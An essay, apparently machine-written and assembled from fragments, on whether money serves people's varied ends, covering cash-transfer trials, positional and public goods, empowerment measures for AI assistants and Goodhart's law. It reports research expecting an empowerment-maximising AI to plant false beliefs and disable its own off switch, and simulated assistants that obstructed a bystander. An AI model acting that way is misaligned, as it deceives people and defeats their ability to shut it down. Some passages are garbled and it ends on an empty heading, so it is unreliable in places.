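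A ministry that judged the trial by earnings would count this as a loss, although the recipients chose it. Someone who wanted the recipients to get better jobs would also be disappointed, since Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality. The variety of spending doesn't prove that different people used the money for different ends, because everyone might have bought a little of everything. McIntosh and Zeitlin looked for groups of Rwandan households that responded differently and found very few signs of any. They also point out that the effects of small payments are hard to detect because the payments change many outcomes slightly. A comparison on one outcome, such as child growth, therefore tends to understate what cash does.

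Another American trial gave 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*, published in 2025, reports results over the first three years. Mothers who got $333 did more enriching activities with their children, but they did not report significantly less hardship, and standard measures of their own well-being did not improve.

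These trials support giving cash as a default when the giver knows little about the recipients, though extra money may not help with some ends. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the $1,000 trial, wrote in a report quoted by Futurism that cash alone cannot address chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. More money can be a poor guide to what people want for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

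### Things that change when somebody buys them

Waldfogel's students left out sentimental value, which is often the main point of a present. A scarf from a friend shows that she thought about what you would like, and you couldn't buy that with the money she spent.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we use some things but respect or love others, and that markets suit the things we use. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel separated goods that stop working when someone buys them from goods that still work but that perhaps nobody should sell, such as kidneys. Friendship and honours are of the first kind. A hired friend isn't a friend, because we want friends to come partly for our sake and not for a fee. A bought honour fails because it is no longer evidence of what the judges thought.

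Suppose a lifeboat station awards a medal for courage each year, and a donor offers £20,000, enough for a new engine, in exchange for the next one. If the station accepts and people find out, the donor's medal won't be evidence of courage, and earlier winners' medals will be weaker evidence of it. The station can reasonably offer to name the boat after him instead, because nobody takes a boat's name as evidence of courage.

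Money can still help people with ends of this kind. If Ada's closest friend lives 300 miles away, £80 for the train helps their friendship in a way that £80 paid to the friend for her company would not. A trustee can therefore still use money as a stand-in for these goods, because the trustee can pay for things that make friendship easier. But money fails as a replacement for the goods themselves, as when a council cancels a weekly lunch for lonely pensioners and sends them the cost of the food.

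A payment may also change how people behave towards one another. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late parents. For the next twelve weeks, six of the centres fined parents who were more than ten minutes late a small amount, 10 shekels a child. The number of late parents at those centres rose to nearly twice what it had been, and it didn't fall when the fine ended.

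The usual explanation for this is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase, so parents stopped feeling guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which nobody's feelings change. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would respond if they were often late, and they took the small fine to be the worst it would do. If the first explanation is right, an apology and an appeal to parents might restore the favour, whereas a manager who had merely seemed too lenient could raise the fine.

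The result is less secure than its fame suggests. It comes from a few centres in one city, and as Gneezy and Rustichini noted in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the original data were weekly averages for each centre, which can't show whether the same parents came late more often or new ones joined them. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues retested the finding in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* with survey experiments, which are good for asking about people's reasons but show only what people think they would do. The original study also tested only a small fine, so it doesn't show that fines in general encourage what they punish.

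Suppose a centre had 10 late parents a week before the fine and has 20 afterwards. It now collects 200 shekels a week, but whether the policy is a success depends on how it affects the teacher who stays late. If she gets the money and prefers 20 paid delays to 10 unpaid ones, the fine has become a fair price for extra care. If the centre keeps the money, she waits for ten more parents each week without pay, and a manager who looks only at income will still think the policy a success.

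### Gains that cancel out

Some things are worth having only because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and compared the people who seek them to a crowd standing on tiptoe. One person on tiptoe sees better, but when everyone stands that way, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable.

Suppose 300 children sit an exam for 100 places at a school. A grant gives every family £1,000, all of them spend it on tutoring, and every child's mark goes up by five points. The same 100 children get in, so the £300,000 has achieved nothing beyond what the children learned and the tutors earned. A ministry that used family income as its measure would still record a gain for all 300 families.

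Extra money for housing isn't wasted in the way it was on tutoring, but when families compete for the same home, it doesn't help more of them get it. Suppose three families can pay up to £200,000, £210,000 and £220,000 for the only cottage with a view of the harbour. In an auction, the third family gets it for just over £210,000. If each family receives another £20,000 and is willing to add it to its bid, the third family still gets the cottage, but for just over £230,000. The seller now has the winner's extra £20,000, and the other two families can spend theirs on something else.

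The trustee of a small fund needs to worry about positional goods only if two of the cousins want the same one, as when Ada and Ben both want the cottage. But when a government raises everyone's income together, money fails as a measure of progress towards these ends, and a larger payment doesn't help. The government has to create more school places or change how children compete for them, for example by holding a lottery among all who pass. Asking families to stop tutoring is unlikely to be enough, because each might prefer a general agreement to stop but would have a reason to break it.

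Few goods are purely positional. Tutoring may help a child outrank her classmates, but it may also teach her algebra that she will use for the rest of her life. An official can separate these two benefits by asking parents whether they would still pay for the lessons if every other child had them too. If most would, the lessons have value apart from rank, and money serves that part of the parents' end in the usual way.

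### Goods that nobody can buy alone

A *public good*, such as street lighting or clean air, is one that people can enjoy without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from anyone. A household may badly want a public good and have the money to pay its share of the cost, but still be unable to buy it, because that share alone pays for almost nothing.

Suppose a council has £60,000 for 200 coastal households and could give each of them £300. It could instead spend the money on a sea wall that would save each of the 160 households near the shore £500 in repairs, or £80,000 in all. No household can build the wall with £300. If the council hands out the cash and then asks for contributions, a family near the shore may hope that the others will pay. If only 150 families give their £300, they will raise £45,000, which is £15,000 less than the wall costs.

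The council can't simply replace the cash with the wall either, because the 40 households on the hill would lose £300 each and get nothing in return. It could instead pay everyone the £300 and charge each household near the shore £375 for the wall. Those households would still gain £125 each from the wall, and the ones on the hill would keep their cash. This works because a map shows who lives near the shore. If the benefit depended on private tastes, as with a public garden, some people would have a reason to understate how much they wanted it.

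The problem is how people spend money. Money is still a good way to compare the wall's benefits with its cost, so public goods call for a supplement to cash, but money can still stand in for people's different ends. McIntosh and Zeitlin accept that missing markets or effects on other people can justify aid in kind. The Rwandan programme also trained local health workers, who may help families for years in ways that a survey after one year could not detect. McIntosh and Zeitlin also mention studies in which cash raised food prices for neighbours who had received none, because local markets worked badly.

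### Commitments that people refuse to price

Clara might be unable to say whether entering her community would be better than running a clinic abroad. If she thought them equally good, another £1,000 a year at the clinic would be enough to make her choose it. But the extra money might make no difference to her. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. He took the mark of incommensurability to be that one option can be improved slightly without becoming better than the other.

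Clara may only be unsure which life is better, but a person can know both lives well and still find that a slightly higher salary doesn't affect the choice. Either way, an analyst who asks her how much money would make up for losing the community won't get a number. She may still be able to compare the options in some cases, such as if the clinic's budget doubled and it could treat many more patients.

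Raz also thought that refusing some exchanges is part of being committed to someone, and that a person willing to trade a spouse's companionship for money already has a different kind of marriage. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their husband or wife for a month, yet they take jobs that keep them away as long.

Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can increase their opposition. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to roughly 600 Israeli settlers, 500 Palestinian refugees and 700 Palestinian students. Each deal required their side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as a large sum of money. In others, the opposing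 side symbolically gave up a sacred claim of its own. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal and the symbolic concession reduced it.

The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, wrote in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) that the team had since found similar effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, including on issues that had not begun as religious ones, such as Iran's nuclear programme. That is wider support than the day-care finding has, but much of it comes from the same group of researchers. It also concerns what people say about hypothetical deals. People angered by a survey question may behave differently when a government makes a real offer and their neighbours want to accept it.

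### The economist's reply

Economists often answer that people put a price on everything, whether or not they admit it. A man who calls his friendships priceless may still move 200 miles away from his friends for a job that pays £8,000 a year more. A council may decide not to rebuild a junction for £30 million, even though doing so would prevent one death a decade. On this view, people who refuse to name a price still make the trade-off, but they make it harder for anyone to notice when it is a bad one.

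This is right about the council. It can't spend without limit on every danger. If it spends £30 million to prevent one death at a junction but refuses to spend £1 million to prevent one at a crossing, it could save more lives with the same money. Comparing the two figures helps, even if nobody thinks they measure what a life is worth.

The reply is weaker about the man who moves. His choice shows that he preferred the whole package of new job and distant friends to the one he had, and that he accepted some damage to his friendships as a side effect of moving. It doesn't show that he would take £8,000 a year to stop seeing his friends, any more than going away to work shows that someone would take a fee to leave his wife.

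The peace-deal experiments are a more direct test. If people who refuse an offer have a secret price, adding money should bring them closer to accepting and make them less hostile, but it made them more hostile. An economist can answer that the offer was itself an insult, and that people weigh insults along with money. This explanation is sensible and partly supported by the experiments, since participants became less hostile when the other side made a symbolic concession. They were willing to make trade-offs, though not for money. If so, the value of a compromise depends on who offers what and why, and an analyst can't give it the fixed sum needed to use money as a stand-in and compare it with other considerations.

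Suppose a planned road would save drivers £1 million but cross a burial ground that matters to 40 families. The families could pay at most £500 each to protect it, or £20,000 in all, but they would refuse any sum to give it up. If the council values the burial ground by what the families can pay, it will hardly count against the road. Valuing it by what they would accept gives no figure, and would let a few families block any road by refusing every offer.

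The council should leave the graves out of the sum and work out what it would cost to avoid them. If a detour costs £150,000, the council can ask openly whether the county should pay for it, and it probably should. If a detour costs £50 million, the council may have to refuse. Refusing sets a limit on what the county will spend, without requiring the families to agree that their graves are worth less than £50 million. The families might still consent to moving the graves with proper rites and an apology, if the council asks about those before it mentions compensation.

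People can also pretend that something is sacred in order to bargain for more money. The council can check whether the families have turned down money before, or have given up anything to look after the graves. If a family's objections disappear when the offer reaches £5,000, money was an adequate measure for that family.

### Dividing a settlement

An organisation with money to hand out can look for these ends before it divides the total. Suppose a quarry company pays £600,000 to a village of 300 households, or £2,000 each. The parish council asks people what they hope to do with the money. Many want the silted river cleared. This would cost £90,000, and the average household would pay £500 to have it done. Nobody can clear the river alone, so the council pays for that before dividing the rest.

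Sixty boat owners also each want one of the harbour's 20 moorings. Extra cash would let them bid up the rents but wouldn't add a mooring, so the council asks the harbour company to keep the rents fixed and let the owners take turns. The volunteers who run the summer fair want it to continue. The council buys them a £3,000 marquee instead of offering wages, because wages might make the fair feel like a badly paid job. It should ask them whether they would see wages that way, since some may have stopped helping because they can't afford to work unpaid.

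The company then offers another £100,000 for permission to dig under the old chapel. The council keeps this offer separate from the settlement and takes it to the congregation, whose members may refuse however much the company offers. After the spending on the river and the marquee, £507,000 of the settlement is left, and each household gets £1,690 to spend as it likes.

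## Counting open options instead of goods

The £1,690 is useful to each household because of what it lets them choose. So someone acting for people with different ends could try to leave them with more options, without considering which ones they will choose. Options are harder to count than pounds, but this approach would cover things that money measures badly, such as whether a footpath stays open or a student can still change course.

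### Not knowing what you will want

In 1979 the economist David Kreps explained why someone unsure of her future tastes prefers a larger menu. Suppose Ada is booking a table for next Friday. She expects to want fish, but there is a 30 per cent chance she will want curry instead. If she wants fish, fish is worth 10 to her and curry 3. If she wants curry, curry is worth 9 and fish 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2, and one that serves both is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9, or 9.7. She should be willing to travel a little farther to the second restaurant, although she will probably order fish.

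Kreps reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from a person's consistent ranking of menus and asking when this kind of uncertainty could explain it. He needed two conditions. Adding a dish must never make a menu worse, and if adding curry to a menu doesn't improve it, adding curry must still not improve it after the restaurant adds other dishes. Anyone who meets both conditions ranks menus as if she had listed the moods she might be in, found the best dish on each menu for each mood, and added up the values of those dishes.

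Some people don't meet the conditions in Kreps's account. A man who has given up drinking may prefer a café with no wine list because he doesn't trust himself with one. A dish that Ada wouldn't order in any mood adds nothing for her. So Kreps's account gives a reason to keep options open, but doesn't imply that every option is worth the same. Someone booking for Ada would still need some idea of her likely moods.

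### Freedom as a number of options

Other economists wanted to measure freedom of choice without asking about anyone's tastes at all. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms, or basic assumptions, leave only one way to do it. In words, the axioms are:

1. Any two menus with a single option each give the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
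2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Anyone who accepts these axioms has to rank menus by the number of options on them. Suppose a community centre can offer pottery, yoga on Mondays and yoga on Tuesdays. The first axiom implies that pottery alone gives as much freedom as Tuesday yoga alone. If we add Monday yoga to both, the third axiom implies that pottery and Monday yoga give as much freedom as the two yoga classes. Repeating steps like this shows that all menus of the same size give equal freedom. The second axiom ranks two classes above one, and adding another class to each menu ranks three above two, and so on.

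Under the third axiom, a new option adds the same value whether or not it resembles an existing one, so a second yoga class adds as much freedom as a pottery class would. Counting Aldby's three hotels as three destinations has the same fault.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and Sen objected that it ignores how good the options are. If freedom is measured by counting, three jobs that a woman would hate give her as much freedom as three that she would love. A defender could reply that the axioms are about freedom alone, and that someone with a single option has no choice even if she likes it. That is a fair defence of the first axiom as a claim about choice, but it doesn't help someone looking for a stand-in objective, who wants people to have options because options help them get what they want.

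Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, later studied rankings that use both a person's preferences and her freedom of choice. This meets Sen's objection, but the ranker must now know her preferences, which counting was meant to avoid. The theory also starts from a fixed list of options. Ryan (2012) notes in lecture slides that it therefore ignores "negative freedoms", roughly freedom from interference by others. If a footpath closes, the count falls by one whether a landslide buried it or a landowner fenced it off.

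Suppose a job centre has a target of three offers for each claimant, and an adviser meets it by offering a mother three night-shift jobs at the same warehouse. If she can't leave her children at night, she can't accept any of them. The centre could instead ask each claimant to cross out the jobs she couldn't take and group those she considers much the same, then count each group as one option. She wouldn't have to say which job she liked best.

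### Machines that don't know what people want

Designers of machines that help people have a problem like the trustee's, because the machine often can't infer what its user is trying to do. Some have borrowed a measure called *empowerment*, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can influence which future states come about. Formally, it is the most information, in bits, that her actions could carry about the state that follows.

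If a woman has four levers and each reliably opens a different gate, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the levers open the same gate, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the gates open at random whatever she does, it is zero, even though any of the four might open. Empowerment therefore measures how many different results she can control.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, report what they believe was the first successful use of this idea to assist real people. They began with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but wasn't told where she wanted to go. One version tried to infer her goal from her movements, and another tried to increase the number of states she could reach. They ran 100 trials with goals in random places.

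When the person started in the centre, the empowering assistant always got her out, and she took 4.8 steps on average to reach her goal. The assistant that inferred goals was faster, at about 2.6 steps, when it had only two goals to consider and one of them was right. When it had to consider every square, she reached her goal only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the square she wanted and she then had no way to show that it was wrong. So an assistant should help a person with her likely goals if it knows the few things she might want, but increasing her options is more useful if it doesn't know them.

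They then asked 20 people to land a spacecraft between two flags in a video game. A software co-pilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary co-pilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that also got a small reward for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the reward was based on the spread of places the craft reached in ten short random simulations. The second co-pilot mostly kept the craft steady. Players' comments suggested that they had less control over sideways movement, but that most could use the extra stability to steer better.

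### Coding assistants that stop sooner

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. These assistants often start well but keep writing past a point where the programmer had something else in mind. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

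They trained it on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. At a random point in each solution, a language model estimated how predictable the following text was, and the assistant learned to suggest only the part that was predictable enough. In the version they tested on people, the cut-off was a probability of 1 in 16. Suppose the next three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36, and the fourth has a probability of 0.1. All four together have a probability of 0.036, below the cut-off, so the suggestion ends after the third.

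Eighteen people tried the assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with this assistant and a comparison assistant, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
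| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have liked it because it interrupted less and left them less to correct. The study doesn't show that they had more control over their programs, and an untrained assistant with a tighter limit on length might have done nearly as well. However, when another language model played the programmer, the trained assistants led to more correct programs than untrained ones with shorter limits, which is some evidence that a tighter limit wouldn't have been enough. All the problems were competition exercises, which differ from most programming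 work.

Predictability is also only loosely linked to empowerment. If anyone can predict what a programmer will type next, typing it gives her little influence over the result. But an unpredictable choice may have little influence too, such as whether she calls a variable "total" or "sum", since the program will work the same either way. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that predictability gives only a rough upper limit on empowerment.

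### Power as the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think Klyubin's measure says too little about whether people can achieve goals. They draw on Sen's idea of capability, but they don't use a list of important abilities, which they think would be difficult to compile. They count every goal that a person might have, whether or not she has it. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are her chances of reaching each possible goal if she tried, then

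her power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

Four goals she can reach with certainty give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Eight goals, each of which she can reach with a probability of one half, give 8 × ¼ = 2 inside the brackets, so only 1 bit. In the full version, a goal she can reach only later counts for somewhat less.

Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals that people can rely on reaching. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, where each toss has two possible outcomes and all four are different. Adding up the plain probabilities gives 2 in both cases. Adding up their squares gives 2 for the certain outcomes but 1 for the coin tosses, so the person has 1 bit of power in the first case and none in the second. Heitzig and Potham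 give reasons for using squares in particular, but any exponent above 1 would also favour reliable goals.

The formula uses people's actual chances of getting what they want, including the chance that they choose by mistake, so adding options can reduce their power. Suppose a woman is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. With 3 options, she gets what she wants 10 times in 12 and her power is about 1.1 bits. With 9 options, she gets it 10 times in 18 and her power rises to about 1.5 bits, but with 30 options she gets it 10 times in 39 and her power falls to about 1.0 bits. A pension scheme that offers its members 30 funds may therefore leave them less able to get what they want than one that offers nine.

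To add power up across people, Heitzig and Potham use

group power = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−*a* × power)).

The number *a* must be positive, and a higher value protects people with little power more. If *a* is 1 and all goals are certain, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they can reach, and the group's power rises as the sum of these contributions falls. Suppose Ada and Ben can each reach four goals. The sum is ¼ + ¼, or 0.5, so the group's power is 1 bit. A change that lets Ada reach 32 goals and Ben only two raises the sum to about 0.53. The group's power then falls to about 0.9 bits, even though Ada gains three bits and Ben loses only one.

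Heitzig and Potham prove that if *a* is 1 and two people each have two goals to choose between, no gain to one of them can make up for the other losing her last choice. If *a* is 2, even gains to three other people can't make up for it. But the gains of a larger group can still outweigh her loss. If *a* is 1, raising each of 100 other people from 2 goals to about 2.02 would be enough. Preventing this however much the 100 gained would require an *a* of at least 6.7. A designer who wants to guarantee everyone some choice would do better to make that a separate rule.

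The paper is theoretical. Nobody has yet shown that a machine following the formula would help real people, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find its faults. They also expect some troubling behaviour. A machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate and so reach more goals. It would probably let people pause it but would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people could do less without its help.

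### Options taken from somebody else

A person can gain options because somebody else loses them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help the user and had no instructions about the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and checked whether the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

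| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence when it increased the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and others froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander as an obstacle, while one increasing the user's empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random and so had less reason to stop it. If so, an assistant that ignored the user's goal was sometimes better for the bystander.

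The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much it lost. They also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant might have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counted as worse off because the trained assistant had not helped it. Whether failing to help counts as harm depends on what the assistant owed the bystander.

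Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 grids where the bystander had been losing influence, this assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less as a result. Yang and colleagues say that nobody has a correct set of weights for deciding whom to favour. Adding up people's options therefore requires the same kind of judgement about whom to favour as adding up their money.

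Their example of a manager's scheduling assistant shows how this could happen in an office. Suppose two teams share a meeting room with eight free slots, and each can initially choose among four. The assistant provisionally books seven for the manager's team so that she can decide later. The total is still eight, but the other team has only one slot left and therefore no choice. The office could detect this by counting each team's slots separately, and could prevent it by cancelling any booking the manager hasn't confirmed by the day before.

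### Choosing which goals to count

Heitzig and Potham accept that the list of possible goals can distort their measure if it divides some goals much more finely than others, whether by accident or through manipulation. They suggest that a designer could instead treat every possible state of the world as a goal. But then the result depends on which differences the machine's model of the world records. In Du and colleagues' grid, the assistant counted the blocks' positions as well as the person's position, although she may have cared only about where she could go.

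Suppose the manager of a care home with 20 residents can afford either a minibus or a private room for family calls. The minibus could reach 12 places, and a typical resident has three relatives to call. If the manager counts each place and each relative as an option, the minibus offers 12 options and the room offers three. If the manager counts an afternoon out as one option and a private talk with family as another, each offers one. Neither count is a mistake, but to choose between them the manager has to judge how much it matters to a resident to have 12 destinations instead of one.

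She can ask the residents what they would like to do this year but can't. If 15 name a private talk with their family and six name an outing, the room is the better choice, though she should still look for a cheaper way to arrange some outings. Asking them requires learning something about their ends, which counting options was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar compromise for machines, which could give more weight to goals that a person seems likely to have and change the weights as they learn more. The designer of an assistant for millions of people can't interview them all, but can publish the assistant's starting list of goals so that people whose goals are missing can object.

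## Keeping the measure from replacing the ends

A measure may serve people's ends at first but stop serving them after years of pursuit. People may grow attached to the quantity and forget what they wanted it for. Or they may remember their ends, but somebody pays them to raise the quantity and they find ways to do it that help nobody. In both cases the quantity rises without advancing the ends, but the remedies differ. If Ada has grown fond of her balance, asking her about it may be enough, but a trustee with a badly designed bonus needs a new contract.

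### How money becomes an end

Mill explained the first process in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, chapter four of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy. But a man who repeatedly uses money to get pleasant things comes to associate the two, until having money pleases him even when he doesn't mean to buy anything. Mill thought that people often want to possess money more than to use it, and that this desire can keep growing as the desires it once served fade.

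Mill didn't think people who want money for its own sake were making a mistake. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why some people want virtue for its own sake. He answered that something people first want as a means can become part of their happiness, and he used money as an example. G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this is a plain contradiction. He argued that if people want money for itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they want, and that coins can hardly be part of a feeling. Mill's defenders can answer that by happiness he meant a life made up of things a person enjoys, which could include owning a fortune.

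The dispute matters to Ada's trustee. If Ada now enjoys her balance more than she would enjoy the voyage, then on Mill's view a larger fund serves her well. Money still tracks her ends, but only because pursuing it has changed them. The trustee can't tell from the accounts whether Ada has changed her mind about sailing or just stopped thinking about it, but could ask her whether she would be content never to go.

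### Ice cream and chocolate

Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have shown that something like this can happen within minutes. In one experiment in *Medium maximization* (2003), students could work for six minutes and get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and get a gallon of pistachio. According to AcaWiki's summary of the results, about three quarters chose the shorter task, since most people prefer vanilla. A second group had the same choice, but six minutes earned 60 points and seven earned 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

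The points had no other use, so 60 was worth no more than 50. The seventh minute seemed to earn 40 points, but it only changed the flavour. Hsee and his colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they describe two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a job reliably pays 50 raffle tickets that may win nothing. It can also make returns look steady when they are shrinking. If a café gives a customer a stamp towards a free lunch with every coffee, the twentieth stamp looks as good as the first, even if she will never want a second free lunch. Spiller and Ariely (2020) likewise conclude that introducing a medium makes people focus on it beyond what it will eventually get them.

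In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and another group of colleagues tested whether people keep earning after they have enough. This is hard to establish outside a laboratory, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement or may like the job. The experiment removed those reasons. Participants listened to piano music and could press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise, like someone sawing wood. They earned a chocolate after enough noises. After five minutes, they had another five to eat what they had earned, and they knew beforehand that they couldn't take leftovers home.

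Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises, and others for every 120. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the first group earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the second group earned 2.5. A separate group who heard the procedure described thought about four chocolates would be the right number, so the high earners probably hadn't eaten too few. *Overearning* reports that people worked about the same amount at either rate. The averages imply roughly 214 noises for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, so the high earners may have eased off a little, but they still earned more than twice what they ate.

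They gave up only some piano music to earn the chocolates they wasted. In a second study, earning too much made the reward itself worse. Participants earned jokes, and a computer showed all of them within three minutes, so earning more jokes left less time to read each one. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier.

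In remarks reprinted by the Association for Psychological Science, Michael Norton of Harvard Business School suggested that people choose to accumulate partly because money and sweets are easier to count than happiness. This would also explain why a brief question helped, because it made people think about the jokes themselves before they had any to count.

These experiments are narrow. Five minutes of listening to noise is very different from a career, and bored participants may have pressed the key for something to do. *Overearning*, from the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, criticises the researchers for generalising far too much, although Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he was suggesting only what might happen in real life and hoped others would run field studies. Both papers come from groups led by the same psychologist, and results of this kind often fail to replicate.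 Replication Index, a website about research methods, cites a 2026 project by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the originally significant claims held up. The findings are enough to justify a trustee asking a quick question once a year, but they give little reason to override the answer.

Evidence from ordinary life is even harder to interpret. Chicago Booth Review reports that American output per hour rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell by less than 10 per cent, from 1,963 hours to 1,790. Perhaps people were accumulating wealth without thinking about what it was for, but they may equally have known that they wanted larger houses and better medicine.

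### When somebody is paid by the measure

The second process can happen without anyone being confused. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, which had moved fairly predictably with other parts of the economy until officials tried to use it to guide policy. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

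A library that counts loans is a simple example of the law. When nobody cares about the figure, a rise in loans probably means people are reading more. If the council starts funding libraries by the number of loans, a librarian can raise that number by halving the lending period so that readers have to renew. The link between loans and reading depended on librarians having no reason to do this.

A target can do harm even when nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a bonus for the measured tasks discourages work on the rest. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

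Suppose a teacher at Ben's school has ten hours a week outside lessons. She can spend them on exam practice, which raises marks, or on reading with children one at a time, which nobody measures. If she spends *m* hours on practice and *u* on reading, let the total value to the children be √*m* + √*u*, so that the first hour of either does more good than the tenth. She cares equally about both, and without a bonus she gives each five hours. A bonus of size *b* then makes marks worth 1 + *b* times as much to her as before, while reading is worth what it always was. She now maximises

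(1 + *b*)√*m* + √*u*,

and does so by spending (1 + *b*)² times as long on practice as on reading.

| Bonus *b* | Hours of practice | Hours of reading | Value from practice | Value from reading | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With the larger bonus, the value from practice rises by a third but the total falls by about a tenth. If Ben looks only at marks, he will think the bonus is working and may increase it.

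The bonus might also persuade her to work longer. The total exceeds its old level if she works more than about 11 hours when *b* is 1, or 12.5 hours when *b* is 2. The argument for a fixed wage also assumes that she would do a fair amount of both tasks without a bonus. If someone would otherwise do nothing, it may be worth paying them by results, even if the results are measured crudely.

Trials of bonuses for teachers have had mixed results. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a programme that offered prizes for exam results in 50 of 100 Kenyan schools. Marks rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but teachers didn't turn up more often or set more homework. They held more exam-practice sessions, and the children didn't keep their gains after the programme ended. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh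 Sundararaman found better results in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where bonuses for maths and language raised marks in both subjects. Pupils also improved in science and social studies, which earned teachers no bonus. Perhaps children who read better also learn more science, so effort on one task helped the others instead of displacing them. An employer considering a bonus therefore has reason to ask whether the unmeasured work competes with the measured work or benefits from it.

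### National income as a target

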